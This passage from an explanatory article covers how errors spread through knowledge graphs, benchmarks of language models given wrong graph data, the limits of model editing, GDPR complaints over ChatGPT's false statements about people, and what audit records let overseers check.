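A wrong statement can affect every answer whose derivation uses it. If s2 is wrong and Acme isn't based in Norway, the mistake affects the answer to the Riverside question, any count of Norwegian companies, and any list of plants with a Norwegian operator.

Software can also derive new wrong statements from an existing one. Qian, Belyi and colleagues (2023), in *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs*, describe a program at Apple that adds reverse links. If the graph records that B is A's spouse, the program records that A is B's spouse. It added 41,108 spouse statements this way, and human evaluators judged 99.7% of its additions accurate. But Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, point out that when a link runs only one way, the reverse statement may be missing or the original may be wrong.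 If the original is wrong, adding the reverse link creates a second wrong statement.

Errors also accumulate along a path. Suppose each statement has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that all the statements on a path are true, followed by the chance that at least one of the two derivations of Norway, s1·s2 and s3·s4, is sound:

| Case | Calculation | Probability |
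|---|---|---|
| Path with two statements | 0.95² | 0.90 |
| Path with four statements | 0.95⁴ | 0.81 |
| At least one of two independent derivations | 1 − (1 − 0.95²)² | 0.99 |
| The same, but s2 and s4 come from one register | 0.95 · (1 − 0.05²) | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that the register is right about both companies or wrong about both. If it is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, both derivations fail. If it is right, the answer Norway is correct as long as s1 or s3 is true, which is almost certain. The second derivation therefore adds very little protection. The polynomial is s1·s2 + s3·s4 whether or not s2 and s4 share a source, so a reader has to follow their references to find out.

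These are probabilities that a derivation is sound, which isn't quite the same as the answer being true, because Norway could be correct by coincidence even if both derivations failed.

Agreement between copies is weak evidence for the same reason. Apple's graph lists the sources for each fact, with a trust score for each. In one example, two sources with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same name for a person. If the scores are probabilities and the sources made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong only 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2). If the second source copied the first, both could be wrong 10% of the time.

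Qian and colleagues' software ranks competing answers partly by how often each one occurs, so a wrong answer that many websites have copied could rank higher. Agreement between Wikipedia and Wikidata has the same weakness when a bot imported the Wikidata statement from Wikipedia.

### Different faults behind the same answer

A stored fact can be wrong in several ways. Each example below changes one thing about the original store, and all of them concern where the companies that operate or own Riverside Plant are based.

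| Fault | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Acme has always been based in Sweden, not Norway. | Sweden is missing. |
| Outdated statement | Borea has moved to Denmark since someone entered s4. | Denmark is missing. |
| Missing statement | The store doesn't contain s4. | Norway has only one derivation. |
| Split identity | s3 uses one identifier for Borea and s4 uses another. | Norway has only one derivation. |
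| Merged identity | The store combines Borea with a Danish company of the same name. | Denmark appears wrongly. |
| Lost time limit | Acme stopped operating the plant in 2015, but s1 has no dates. | Norway has a derivation that is no longer valid. |

In all six cases the query still returns Norway, which is still a correct answer, so a reader who knows this could approve the result without noticing the fault. The fault would show up only in the derivations, the other rows or a later question.

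Outdated statements are hard to recognise because a graph can contain both the old statement and the new one. *Deep Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2024) defines an outdated fact by comparing it with a newer one that has the same subject and object but a different relation. So "Anna, engaged to, Ben" is outdated once the graph also contains "Anna, married to, Ben". The definition doesn't cover Borea's move to Denmark, because the object changes in that case.

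A Wikidata query that skips deprecated statements may still return an old address or a former chief executive. Editors use the deprecated rank for information that is no longer valid, which *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) distinguishes from information that is merely outdated.

Dates can prevent such mistakes if the query uses them. Elizabeth Taylor married Richard Burton twice, so Wikidata has two spouse statements with different start and end times. Simple queries use direct triples, which carry no dates, so both marriages look current. Both also produce the same triple, so they look like one marriage.

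Identity faults arise when software or editors misjudge whether two records describe the same thing. Shenoy and colleagues found more than 2 million Wikidata entries that editors had merged into others, usually because they were duplicates. Nobody knows how many duplicates remain. In GraphRAGProv, a split identity hid the birth date of Aldobrandino's father. The opposite mistake, treating two people as one, is a risk with names such as Michelle Williams, which belongs to two people with verified Facebook pages. A graph that merged them could attribute one woman's work to the other, and every statement would still lead to a genuine source.

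### Why counts and "none" are fragile

One complete derivation is enough to show that Norway is an answer, but a count is correct only if it includes every derivation. Without s4, the earlier count of the plant's operators and owners in Norway falls from 2 to 1. The provenance recorded for that 1, s1·s2, is incomplete, although both statements in it are true.

If the question is whether any owner of the plant is based in Norway, the missing statement changes the answer from "yes" to "none". A missing statement can also add a false answer to a query that excludes something. Without s4, the earlier query for countries that are home to an operator but not an owner would wrongly return Norway.

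Large counts are almost certain to be wrong even in a fairly complete graph. Suppose 100 companies belong in a count, and for each one the graph has a 95% chance, independent of the others, of containing the statement needed to count it. The expected count is 95, and the chance of getting the correct count of 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Real gaps can be much larger. Pham and Tran's *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a 2014 finding that more than 70% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth. A query for everyone born in a particular city would probably have missed most of them. Coverage also varies with fame. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) checked 1,243 triples about 50 prominent entities from a top-1,000 list (about 25 each) and 208 triples about 50 entities chosen at random (about four each).

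An answer of "none" is most reliable when the store is complete for the subject, as a company's list of its own orders may be. For an open graph like Wikidata, it is safer to report an empty result as "no matching statement."

### How many stored facts are wrong?

*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) cites accuracy estimates of over 95% for YAGO2, a graph that draws on Wikipedia, and 99% for Freebase. Such estimates depend on how the checkers treat doubtful cases. In a 2026 check of DBpedia, two annotators sorted triples into valid, unsure and invalid, then counted the unsure ones as invalid.

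Shenoy and colleagues instead studied statements that Wikidata's editors had rejected. They compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata, beginning in October 2014, and found 76.5 million statements that editors or bots had removed and nobody had restored. These were roughly 6% of all the statements that had appeared in the copies. Another 10 million were still there but marked as deprecated, just under 1% of the about 1.15 billion statements Wikidata had in December 2020.

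Neither figure is an error rate. More than a quarter of the removed statements involved an entry that editors had merged into another. Of the removed dates, 61.5% were replaced by the same date in a different format. About 90% of the deprecated statements used just five properties, four of them astronomical measurements such as a star's distance from Earth. Astronomers evidently preferred to keep superseded measurements, whereas editors in other subjects deleted them. The counts also leave out errors nobody had found.

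Rules can find some wrong statements. Wikidata's editors specify, for example, what kinds of thing can have an occupation. Only 0.08% of statements broke a mandatory rule about the type of their subject. Among removed statements subject to such rules, 33% had broken one, so a violation is a useful warning sign. But the rule itself may be wrong. One property, "towards", was supposed to apply only to transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke the rule. Editors had used 28 of them to describe the direction of blood flow in veins. These rules also can't catch a believable falsehood. A false date of death for Stan Lee would pass, because an entry about a person is allowed to have a date of death.

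Vandalism also causes errors. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, describe a case before Lee's in which iPhones gave Bulgaria's national anthem as the pop song "Despacito" after a 2017 edit to the country's Wikidata entry. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to inspect individually. The researchers built a model that ranks edits by how likely another editor is to undo them. To catch 99% of the vandalism in a test set, volunteers would have to review 29% of the edits with this model, compared with 55% with the existing tool.

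Some vandalism on Wikidata goes undetected. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports a manual check of 98 edits by users without trusted status that nobody had undone. Three were damaging but well meant, and one was vandalism. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) estimates that 800,000 acts of vandalism had gone unlabelled over Wikidata's history. Both figures are old and depend on small samples. Anyone who can write to a store can also corrupt it to mislead the systems that read it.

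The best measurement of outdated facts comes from Qian and colleagues at Apple, who compared Wikidata with Wikipedia on facts that people had asked Apple's assistant about. Wikidata lagged by 69 days on average, and by 85 days for facts that had prompted complaints on social media. The properties most often out of date included height, population, age, net worth and date of birth. Since a date of birth never changes, some of the supposedly outdated facts must have been corrected or added in Wikipedia first.

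The researchers then extracted values for 19 properties from Wikipedia. They found 563,945 values that differed from Wikidata's and 495,931 that Wikidata lacked. In two samples of disagreements, human judges preferred the Wikipedia value more than 90% of the time and never preferred Wikidata's. The software copied values from Wikipedia with 99.2% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure whether the values themselves were correct.

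Hogan and colleagues note that a graph can be as current as text when it takes data from a live feed, such as sports scores or share prices. Without such a feed, the checks that keep errors out also slow down updates. Apple's fastest process could bring a change from Wikipedia into its graph within four hours. It filtered out suspected vandalism first, but a false edit that passed the filter would have reached the graph just as quickly.

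### When the graph and the model disagree

An engine running a query has no way to know that a statement is false. A language model might, because it may have learned the correct fact in training. To test whether models use that knowledge, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE. It takes questions with known SPARQL queries and gives a model four versions of the relevant part of Wikidata:

- In the right version, the answer path is intact.
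- In the missing version, one statement on the path is gone.
- In the wrong version, the path leads to a false answer.
- In the competing version, the graph contains both the correct path and the false one.

The question and the model stay the same, so any difference in the answers comes from the graph. The change is more precise than Canedo's, which replaced all the triples with those from another question.

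The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 15 scores 35, the same as one that gets 35 right and declines the rest. If a system has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so it should answer only when q is above one half. The threshold should be higher where a wrong answer does more harm. If one wrong answer cancelled out four correct ones, for instance, the system should answer only when q is above 0.8.

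Pham and Tran tested 675 questions on an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Without any graph, it was right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6%, so its own knowledge wasn't a safe substitute. The methods that followed the graph, or let the model choose without a stated rule, scored 64 to 72 on right graphs and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. The table shows some of them with two methods that rely more on the model's memory:

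| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt allowing both sources | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| FaithfulRAG, which follows the graph | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 |
| USC, which picks the most consistent of several answers | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead, which ignores the graph | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
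| Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

The plain prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge, but it usually followed the graph. When a graph listed Vladimir Lenin as the writer of *The Double Helix*, the model repeated the error. On questions that it could answer correctly without a graph, it was right only 8.2% of the time when given an incorrect graph.

### Why no fixed rule works everywhere

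How well a method does overall depends on how often the graph is right. If f is the share of questions with a right graph and the rest have a wrong one, a method with a fixed rule scores:

S(f) = f · S(right) + (1 − f) · S(wrong)

Each method's score rises linearly with f, the share of graphs that are right. As f goes from 0 to 1, the plain prompt's score rises from −63.9 to 70.5 and Astute RAG's from −8.4 to 40.1. When a quarter of the graphs are right, the plain prompt scores −30.3 and Astute RAG scores 3.7. When nine in ten are right, the plain prompt scores 57.1 and Astute RAG scores 35.3. Astute RAG scores higher when f is below about 65%, and the plain prompt scores higher above that. Someone who knew f could choose the better method each time and do at least as well as either one.

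AdaCAD instead gives the graph more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. A large change shows that the graph and the model disagree, but not which is wrong. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, AdaCAD's average weight on wrong graphs was almost the same whether the model knew the answer (0.345) or not (0.343). On the 267 questions where the model was right and the graph wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the plain prompt. With the plain prompt, the model had mostly declined to answer, and AdaCAD turned many of those refusals into errors.

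Pham and Tran's system instead asks its operator for a prior, an estimate of how often the graph is right before looking at the particular question. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes down what it knows about the question and the graph's facts. It does this six times, because a fact that it repeats every time is more likely to be true.
2. A small trained model estimates how reliable each of these notes is.
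3. The language model states what the graph says and what it knows itself, and proposes an answer.
4. Another small model estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, then adjusts the answers from the graph to match the prior. The system declines if no candidate is above one half.

The adjustment uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

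new odds = old odds · (odds of the stated prior ÷ odds of the training prior)

During training, a quarter of the graphs were right, which is odds of 1 to 3. If an operator sets the prior that the graph is right to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, the odds of each answer from the graph are multiplied by nine, so a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.9. With a prior of 0.1, the same answer would fall to 0.25, and the system wouldn't give it.

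When Pham and Tran set the prior to the true share of correct graphs, their system beat the next-best method by 25.8 points when a quarter of the graphs were correct and by 11.4 points when three-quarters were. The advantage almost disappeared when nearly all the graphs were correct, because following the graph was then the best policy anyway. An operator won't know the true share, but could estimate it by checking a sample of graph facts by hand.

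The answers can also be easier to audit because they separate what the graph states from what the model remembers. When a question asked which award John Steinbeck had received, the graph wrongly gave the Alabama Hall of Fame. The system attributed that to "the provided information" and added that, as far as it knew, he had received the Nobel Prize in Literature. A reader can trace the first claim to a stored statement and knows that the second came from the model's memory and needs a source.

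GRACE probably makes wrong graphs easier to spot than they would be in practice. Its software chose the false answers, and in 101 of the 675 wrong graphs the answer was George Washington. Excluding these barely changed the system's overall score, but other false answers, such as Lenin and the Alabama Hall of Fame, are also easy to spot. The name of a former chief executive is much more believable, and the model may have learned the same outdated name.

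The model's memory, rather than the graph, may be out of date. On questions about owners, chief executives and other facts about organisations, the system scored 16.1 points lower than the plain prompt when the graph was right, partly because it sometimes preferred an old fact from memory. Pham and Tran recommend a prior of 0.9 or more for subjects such as prices and regulations, where the retrieved information is usually newer. On a test about housing law, where the model alone was wrong 60% of the time, their system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt.

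Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model has learned thoroughly. In all six runs, the model named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, but the adviser was Niko Tinbergen. The six runs weren't independent evidence, just as six websites that copied the same error wouldn't be.

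## Does a correction reach every answer?

Suppose an editor learns that Acme has always been based in Sweden, so s2 is false. Anyone who has the polynomial for Norway can work out what happens when the editor withdraws s2, without running the query again. They set s2 to 0:

s1·0 + s3·s4 = s3·s4

Norway is still an answer because Borea owns the plant and is based there. If the editor then adds a statement, s2′, that Acme is based in Sweden, the query returns two rows: Norway, with s3·s4, and Sweden, with s1·s2′. Sweden appears only when the query is run again, because the old polynomial can't contain a statement added after the engine calculated it.

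The replacement needs its own identifier. If the editor changed the country in s2 but kept the identifier, someone tracing an old answer of "Norway" would find a statement about Sweden.

### Finding past answers to review

If a system saved the provenance of its answers, an editor can search it for s2. Here are five past answers and what each should be after the correction:

| Question | Answer given | Saved provenance | Corrected answer |
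|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the companies that operate or own the plant based? | Norway | s1·s2 + s3·s4 | Norway and Sweden |
| Where is the operator based? | Norway | s1·s2 | Sweden |
| How many of the plant's operators and owners are in Norway? | 2 | (s1·s2)⋆1 + (s3·s4)⋆1 | 1 |
| Who owns the plant? | Borea | s3 | Borea |
| Which countries are home to an owner but not an operator? | None | No rows | Norway |

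The search finds the three answers that used s2 and correctly skips the one about who owns the plant. But it misses the answer "None". The query behind it returned nothing because both companies seemed to be in Norway, and an empty result has no row to carry an identifier. The search would also miss an old list of Swedish companies, which should now include Acme. Rerunning every saved query that uses the relation "based in" is slower but safer.

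When a model wrote the answer, the log may record only that s2 was in the prompt. The search will then list some answers that did not depend on s2 and miss any answers where the model gave Acme's country from its weights.

### Where the old fact survives

A corrected statement can take time to reach users because the old one survives in several places:

- **Copies.** A company that imports a public graph once a week may use the old statement for up to a week.
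- **Caches.** Many systems save recent answers to avoid repeating work. A saved "Norway" remains until it expires or software removes it.
- **Derived tables.** A table of companies per country counts Acme under Norway until something updates it.
- **Precomputed summaries.** Some systems have a model summarise parts of a graph in advance. Unless the system recorded which statements the model read, nothing connects the phrase "Acme, a Norwegian operator" to s2.
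- **Text already written.** No change to a database will alter an e-mail or a printed report, so someone has to send a correction.

Databases can update derived tables without recalculating them from the beginning, using a technique called incremental view maintenance. Suppose V is a saved result that joins the table R, which lists the plant's operators and owners, to the table B, which lists where companies are based. When only B changes, the engine joins the changed rows to R and applies the difference:

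ΔV = R ⋈ ΔB

Here Δ means "the change in" and ⋈ means "joined to". Replacing s2 with s2′ removes one derivation of Norway and adds one of Sweden. If V stores the number of derivations for each country, Norway's count falls from 2 to 1, so it stays in the result, and Sweden's rises from 0 to 1, so it is added. Without these counts, the engine couldn't determine whether to remove Norway. Setting every statement to 1 in the polynomial gives the same counts.

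Sums and counts are easy to adjust in this way. A maximum can be harder, because the engine has to find the next largest value if the removed row held the largest. The method also updates only the tables the engine manages, so a spreadsheet exported last month will still contain the old number.

### Deleting a fact or marking it as wrong

Deleting s2 stops new queries from using it, but it can make old answers impossible to explain. If an auditor asks in June why the system answered "Norway" in March, the saved polynomial contains an identifier that no longer matches any record. The auditor can't tell whether the system used a false statement or invented one.

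Deprecating a statement, which Wikidata does with a rank, keeps it but marks it as wrong. An auditor can still read it and follow its reference. Editors and bots can also see that they shouldn't add it again, whereas a program that imports the original source may restore a deleted statement. But every query has to exclude deprecated statements, and software that copies statements without their ranks will treat the deprecated ones as current.

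An auditor can't tell from a mark alone when the system stopped using the statement, or whether the company was never in Norway or has moved. To record this, a store needs two timelines: valid time, when a fact held in the world, and system time, when the store accepted it. Databases that keep both are called bitemporal, and the SQL standard has included commands for querying them since 2011.

### One correction on two timelines

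*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that save facts between conversations. Each fact is a triple with a valid-time period, a system-time period, a confidence score and a semiring label of the kind that produces provenance polynomials. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and relation but different objects, and their valid-time periods overlap.

In Wang's example, a patient called Alice has penicillin recorded as her medication from March. On 15 April, someone enters amoxicillin instead. Suppose the original entry dates from 1 March and the new one corrects a mistake, so it applies to the same period. The store then contains:

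| Medication | True from | True until | Accepted from | Accepted until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1 March | No end date | 1 March | 15 April |
| Amoxicillin | 1 March | No end date | 15 April | No end date |

A lookup takes one date from each timeline. A doctor who checked the store on 1 April for what Alice was taking on 20 March would have got "penicillin", and one who checked on 20 April would have got "amoxicillin". An auditor can run both lookups later and see that the doctor who relied on the earlier answer had wrong information but reported the store's contents accurately.

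If Alice had really changed medication on 15 April, the period for penicillin should end that day and the period for amoxicillin should begin. The periods wouldn't overlap, so there would be no contradiction, and the answer for 20 March would still be penicillin. Similarly, if Acme moved from Norway to Sweden, old answers were right when the system gave them, but if it was always in Sweden, they were wrong from the start.

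TOKI offers four ways to choose between contradictory facts: keep the newest, keep the one with the higher confidence, wait for someone such as a clinician to confirm one, or apply a fixed rule. In each case, it saves the rejected fact, with the time and method of the decision, in a separate audit row that ordinary lookups ignore.

Some agents instead have a language model decide which fact to keep, and the model may choose differently if it repeats the decision later. Wang proves that, in a formal model of such databases, repeated decisions are guaranteed to agree only if the system logs each decision along with the language model's input and settings. Wang also compared eight systems, and every existing one that used a language model as judge had at least one of three faults, including inconsistent decisions and loss of the overwritten fact.

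Neither timeline shows which fact is true. A rule of keeping the newest entry would have kept the false date of death for Stan Lee.

### The same error in many documents

A text collection rarely has just one statement to correct. If a press release wrongly placed Acme in Norway, dozens of newspapers may have repeated the error in their own words. One might call Acme "the Oslo-based operator", which a search for "Norway" wouldn't find. After one article is corrected, a system can still retrieve the others.

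Even after someone edits a document, the search software has to process it again, because it stores passages separately from the original file. Often nobody should edit the document, because the publisher may own it or it may be a historical record that was accurate when it appeared. The system's operator could add a correction notice to the collection, but a search might return the old document without the notice.

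These problems also affect graphs that a program builds from text. If an editor corrects s2 in the graph but leaves the article unchanged, the next rebuild may bring the error back. To prevent this, the system has to save the correction separately and reapply it after each rebuild.

### Editing a model's weights

A model's weights contain no statement to withdraw, but researchers have developed methods, called model editing, for changing individual facts in them without retraining the whole model. Published tests suggested that model editing worked almost perfectly, with success rates around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that those tests had given the models a lot of help.

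In the usual test, the model wrote an answer one piece at a time, and the software replaced any wrong piece with the correct one before the model continued. The software also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any errors the model would have made after that point. It also gave partial credit for partial matches.

Yang and colleagues built a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" They edited a model to correct one answer it had got wrong, then let it answer freely and had another model judge the result. They started again from the original model for each edit. The table gives the share of successful edits for Llama-2-7b-chat:

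| Editing method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The average in the realistic test was 38.5%. WISE and GRACE scored poorly mainly because the edited model often gave the right answer and then added something false. Small changes to the prompt could also affect scores. On another model, Llama-3-8b, adding context before the question reduced GRACE's score from 0.998 to 0.412, even with the other help in place.

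A real system would need many corrections to the same model. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%. They tested only older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

An edit can also produce the desired words without changing the fact the model encodes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* In one example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The result was the same when they used "is not English" as the edit.

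All nine methods failed the negation test on every dataset. They also did much worse when the model had to judge whether a sentence stating the new fact was true or false. This second test is useful because a model might have trouble with the word "not" even without an edit.

The mathematics behind the methods suggests a reason. Most of them look for a small change Δ to a block of weights W that minimises:

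‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

Here k is the model's internal state at the end of the name "Darrieux", and m is the state that would lead it to write "English". Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so k is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore links the name to the word "English", and nothing in the formula requires the output to depend on the words between them.

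### Damage to other facts

Developers can also update a model by training it on examples of the new fact. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected a model's knowledge of other facts. They built a graph of 432,562 facts and checked them against Wikidata. They replaced selected facts with false ones, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", and trained four models on questions and answers about the replacements. The training also included unrelated questions to limit damage to the models' other knowledge.

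Afterwards, the researchers retested the model on facts up to five links away in the graph that it had previously answered correctly. About 36% of the roughly 139,000 answers had become wrong. Facts whose answers appeared in many other facts, as Paris does, were the most likely to change. Updating such facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere.

The researchers then tried to protect a small set of well-connected facts by penalising the model during training if its answers to them changed. With Qwen3.5-9B, this helped, but most of the answers tested still became wrong:

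| Distance from the updated fact | Became wrong without protection | Became wrong with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 links | 79.6% | 66.1% |
| 3 links | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 links | 76.3% | 63.4% |
| 5 links | 74.6% | 63.9% |

The researchers describe this as errors spreading through connected facts, but the rate hardly falls between two links and five, so much of the damage may be general. Another of their experiments supports this reading, because after 100 false updates at once, the same model lost 89.9% of its correct answers about things unconnected to the updates. The damage varied greatly, and Gemma-4-31B lost only 9.3% after a different set of updates.

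The updates were deliberately false, so they conflicted with other information in the models, and a true correction might do less harm. In a graph, by contrast, replacing s2 leaves every other stored statement unchanged and affects only results that depend on where Acme is based.

### A birth date that OpenAI said it couldn't correct

The difficulty of correcting weights led to a legal dispute in April 2024, when the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about OpenAI. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Meyer (2024, *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*) that he was that figure.

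The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected and to learn where a company got their data. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the wrong date of birth ChatGPT gave for Max Schrems because it had no way to do so. It could block the date from answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him. It also didn't disclose where the date had come from.

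The complaint appears to be unresolved. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it wasn't solely responsible for the case. Ireland's authority, which oversees OpenAI in the EU, passed the case to a complaints unit in January 2025. noyb still listed it as pending late that year.

A second complaint concerns ChatGPT's false statement that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had murdered two of his children. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists this complaint as pending too, and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reported in October 2026 that the Irish authority was handling it.

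The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes another case, in which someone asked OpenAI for all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data wasn't indexed by person. It said that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, but that such a search wouldn't find everything about someone. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training, but this wouldn't change models it had already trained.

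OpenAI now invites requests to correct false output, at least outside Europe. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a March 2026 version of OpenAI's privacy policy with instructions for requesting the correction or removal of inaccurate statements about oneself. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* lists 76,626 correction requests, 75,560 of which OpenAI completed at least in part. But the figures don't separate corrections to account details from corrections to what ChatGPT writes about people, so they don't show that OpenAI can now correct a fact in a model's weights.

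If ChatGPT had taken Schrems's date of birth from a knowledge graph, OpenAI could have found the statement, disclosed its source and replaced it without blocking everything else about him. If OpenAI had also saved the provenance of each answer, it could have listed the earlier answers that used the wrong date. If the graph had contained no date, a query would have returned nothing, and ChatGPT could have replied that it had no date.

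A graph wouldn't have prevented every error, though. The tests with altered graphs showed that a model sometimes answers from its training data instead of a correct statement in the graph, so ChatGPT might have repeated the wrong date anyway. A graph also wouldn't have stopped it from inventing the murders in Holmen's case if it could add its own text to what it had looked up.

Keeping the old date for auditors could have created a new legal problem, because Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the wrong date and a two-timeline record would preserve it after the correction. One possible compromise is to delete the date but keep the statement's identifier and the time of the correction. An auditor could then find the affected answers but no longer see what the statement had been.

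## What can an overseer do with these records?

An overseer usually starts reviewing after a model has given one answer, or perhaps thousands, and can examine only what the system saved at the time. An audit record is the saved information that lets someone reconstruct and examine an answer later.

### What to save for each answer

For the question of where the companies that operate or own Riverside Plant are based, the record could have nine fields:

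| Field | What to save | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's exact words, with the date and time | The standard for judging the query |
| Model version | The model's name, version and settings | Lets someone run the model again, without guaranteeing the same output |
| Prompt | Everything the model received, including instructions and retrieved facts | Shows what information the model had |
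| Generated query | The exact SPARQL or SQL that ran | Allows exact replay, together with the snapshot |
| Database snapshot | The version of the data and of the engine | Allows exact replay, together with the query |
| Result | Norway | Confirms that the replay matches |
| Derivation | s1·s2 + s3·s4 | Follows from the query and the snapshot |
| Sources | The reference for each statement, with a dated copy of the page | Lets a reader check the statement even if the page has changed |
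| Final wording | "Both companies are based in Norway." | Shows what the user read |

Replaying a query on the same data and engine should produce the same rows and derivation. But a query that refers to today's date, or takes the first ten rows without specifying an order, may return different results.

When a model translates the question into a query, the query may not fit the question. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs. Changing the low-level software that ran the model made all 1,000 identical, but few auditors control that software. They should therefore examine the saved query instead of asking the model for a new one. Even if a rerun reproduced the query word for word, it would show only that the model writes it consistently, not that it fits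 the question. If a model also wrote the final answer, its wording is uncertain too, but an auditor can compare it with the saved result.

The prompt field should hold the text that the model received, not the text that a search found. In one of Ozturk and Aydiner's experiments, software shortened the retrieved material to fit the model's limits, and in 118 of 221 cases this cut out the passage containing the answer. A log of search results would have listed those passages even though the model never received them. After a repair, the passage reached the model in all 221 cases.

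### Storage and privacy

Text records take little space. If each needs 50 kilobytes, a system that answers 100,000 questions a day produces about 1.8 terabytes of them a year. A store with two timelines can recover its past contents, so the system doesn't need a full copy of a large database for every answer, which would be impractical. Computing derivations only on request also saves space, but an editor who withdraws s2 then has to recalculate every saved answer to find the ones affected.

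Testing whether each source influenced an answer takes far more computation. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a model ten passages per question and measured each passage's influence by removing it and generating the answer again. This takes about 11 runs per question, so they switched the test off for their full set of 7,405 questions. In one question they did test, a cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited passages changed the output. However, their method scores passages relative to one another and by design labels about half of them influential, so some of the seven may have had only small effects. An overseer who can't test every answer this way could test a sample.

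An audit record can be more sensitive than the answer it explains. In the earlier example with access levels, a reader with restricted clearance could learn the answer even though s1 was secret. The saved derivation covers all four statements, so anyone who opens the full record needs secret clearance unless the system hides s1. The question can also be private. "Does Anna have a criminal record?" reveals something about the person asking and about Anna, even if the query returns nothing.

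### Measuring an answer claim by claim

Rasheed and colleagues measure how much of an answer a reviewer can verify, which a complete record doesn't show. They use provenance coverage to measure traceability and provenance soundness to measure support. A third measure, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, based on a sample.

Suppose a system answers, "Acme, the larger company, operates Riverside Plant, and Borea owns it. Both are based in Norway." These two sentences contain five claims.

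| Claim | Path | Does the source support it? | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme operates the plant. | s1, company register | Yes | 2 |
| Acme is based in Norway. | s2, company register | Yes | 2 |
| Borea owns the plant. | s3, newspaper report of a planned purchase | No | 5 |
| Borea is based in Norway. | s4, which has no reference | No source | 15 |
| Acme is the larger company. | None, because the model added it | No source | 16 |

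Three of the five claims have a complete path to a source, so coverage is 0.60. Two of the three citations support their claims, so soundness is 0.67. Audit effort is 40/5 = 8 minutes per claim. If the reviewers had sampled only the three claims with sources, audit effort would have been 3 minutes per claim, because the two claims without sources took most of the time.

A system could raise its soundness to 1 by dropping the newspaper citation, but its coverage would then fall to 0.40. Ozturk and Aydiner propose a measure that is harder to manipulate this way, the share of claims that are fully supported. It is 2/5 = 0.40 with or without the citation.

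Rasheed and colleagues add a fourth measure, contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. If a second source placed Acme in Sweden and the answer didn't mention the conflict, the score would be 0 out of 1. They also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This count would be easy to compute, but it could underestimate the effort if, for example, a one-step path led to a 300-page report.

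All of this is a proposal, which the paper illustrates with a constructed example rather than a trial of working systems. In the example, a three-claim answer scores 0.33 for coverage without recorded reasoning and 1.0 with it.

### What two groups tested in autumn 2026

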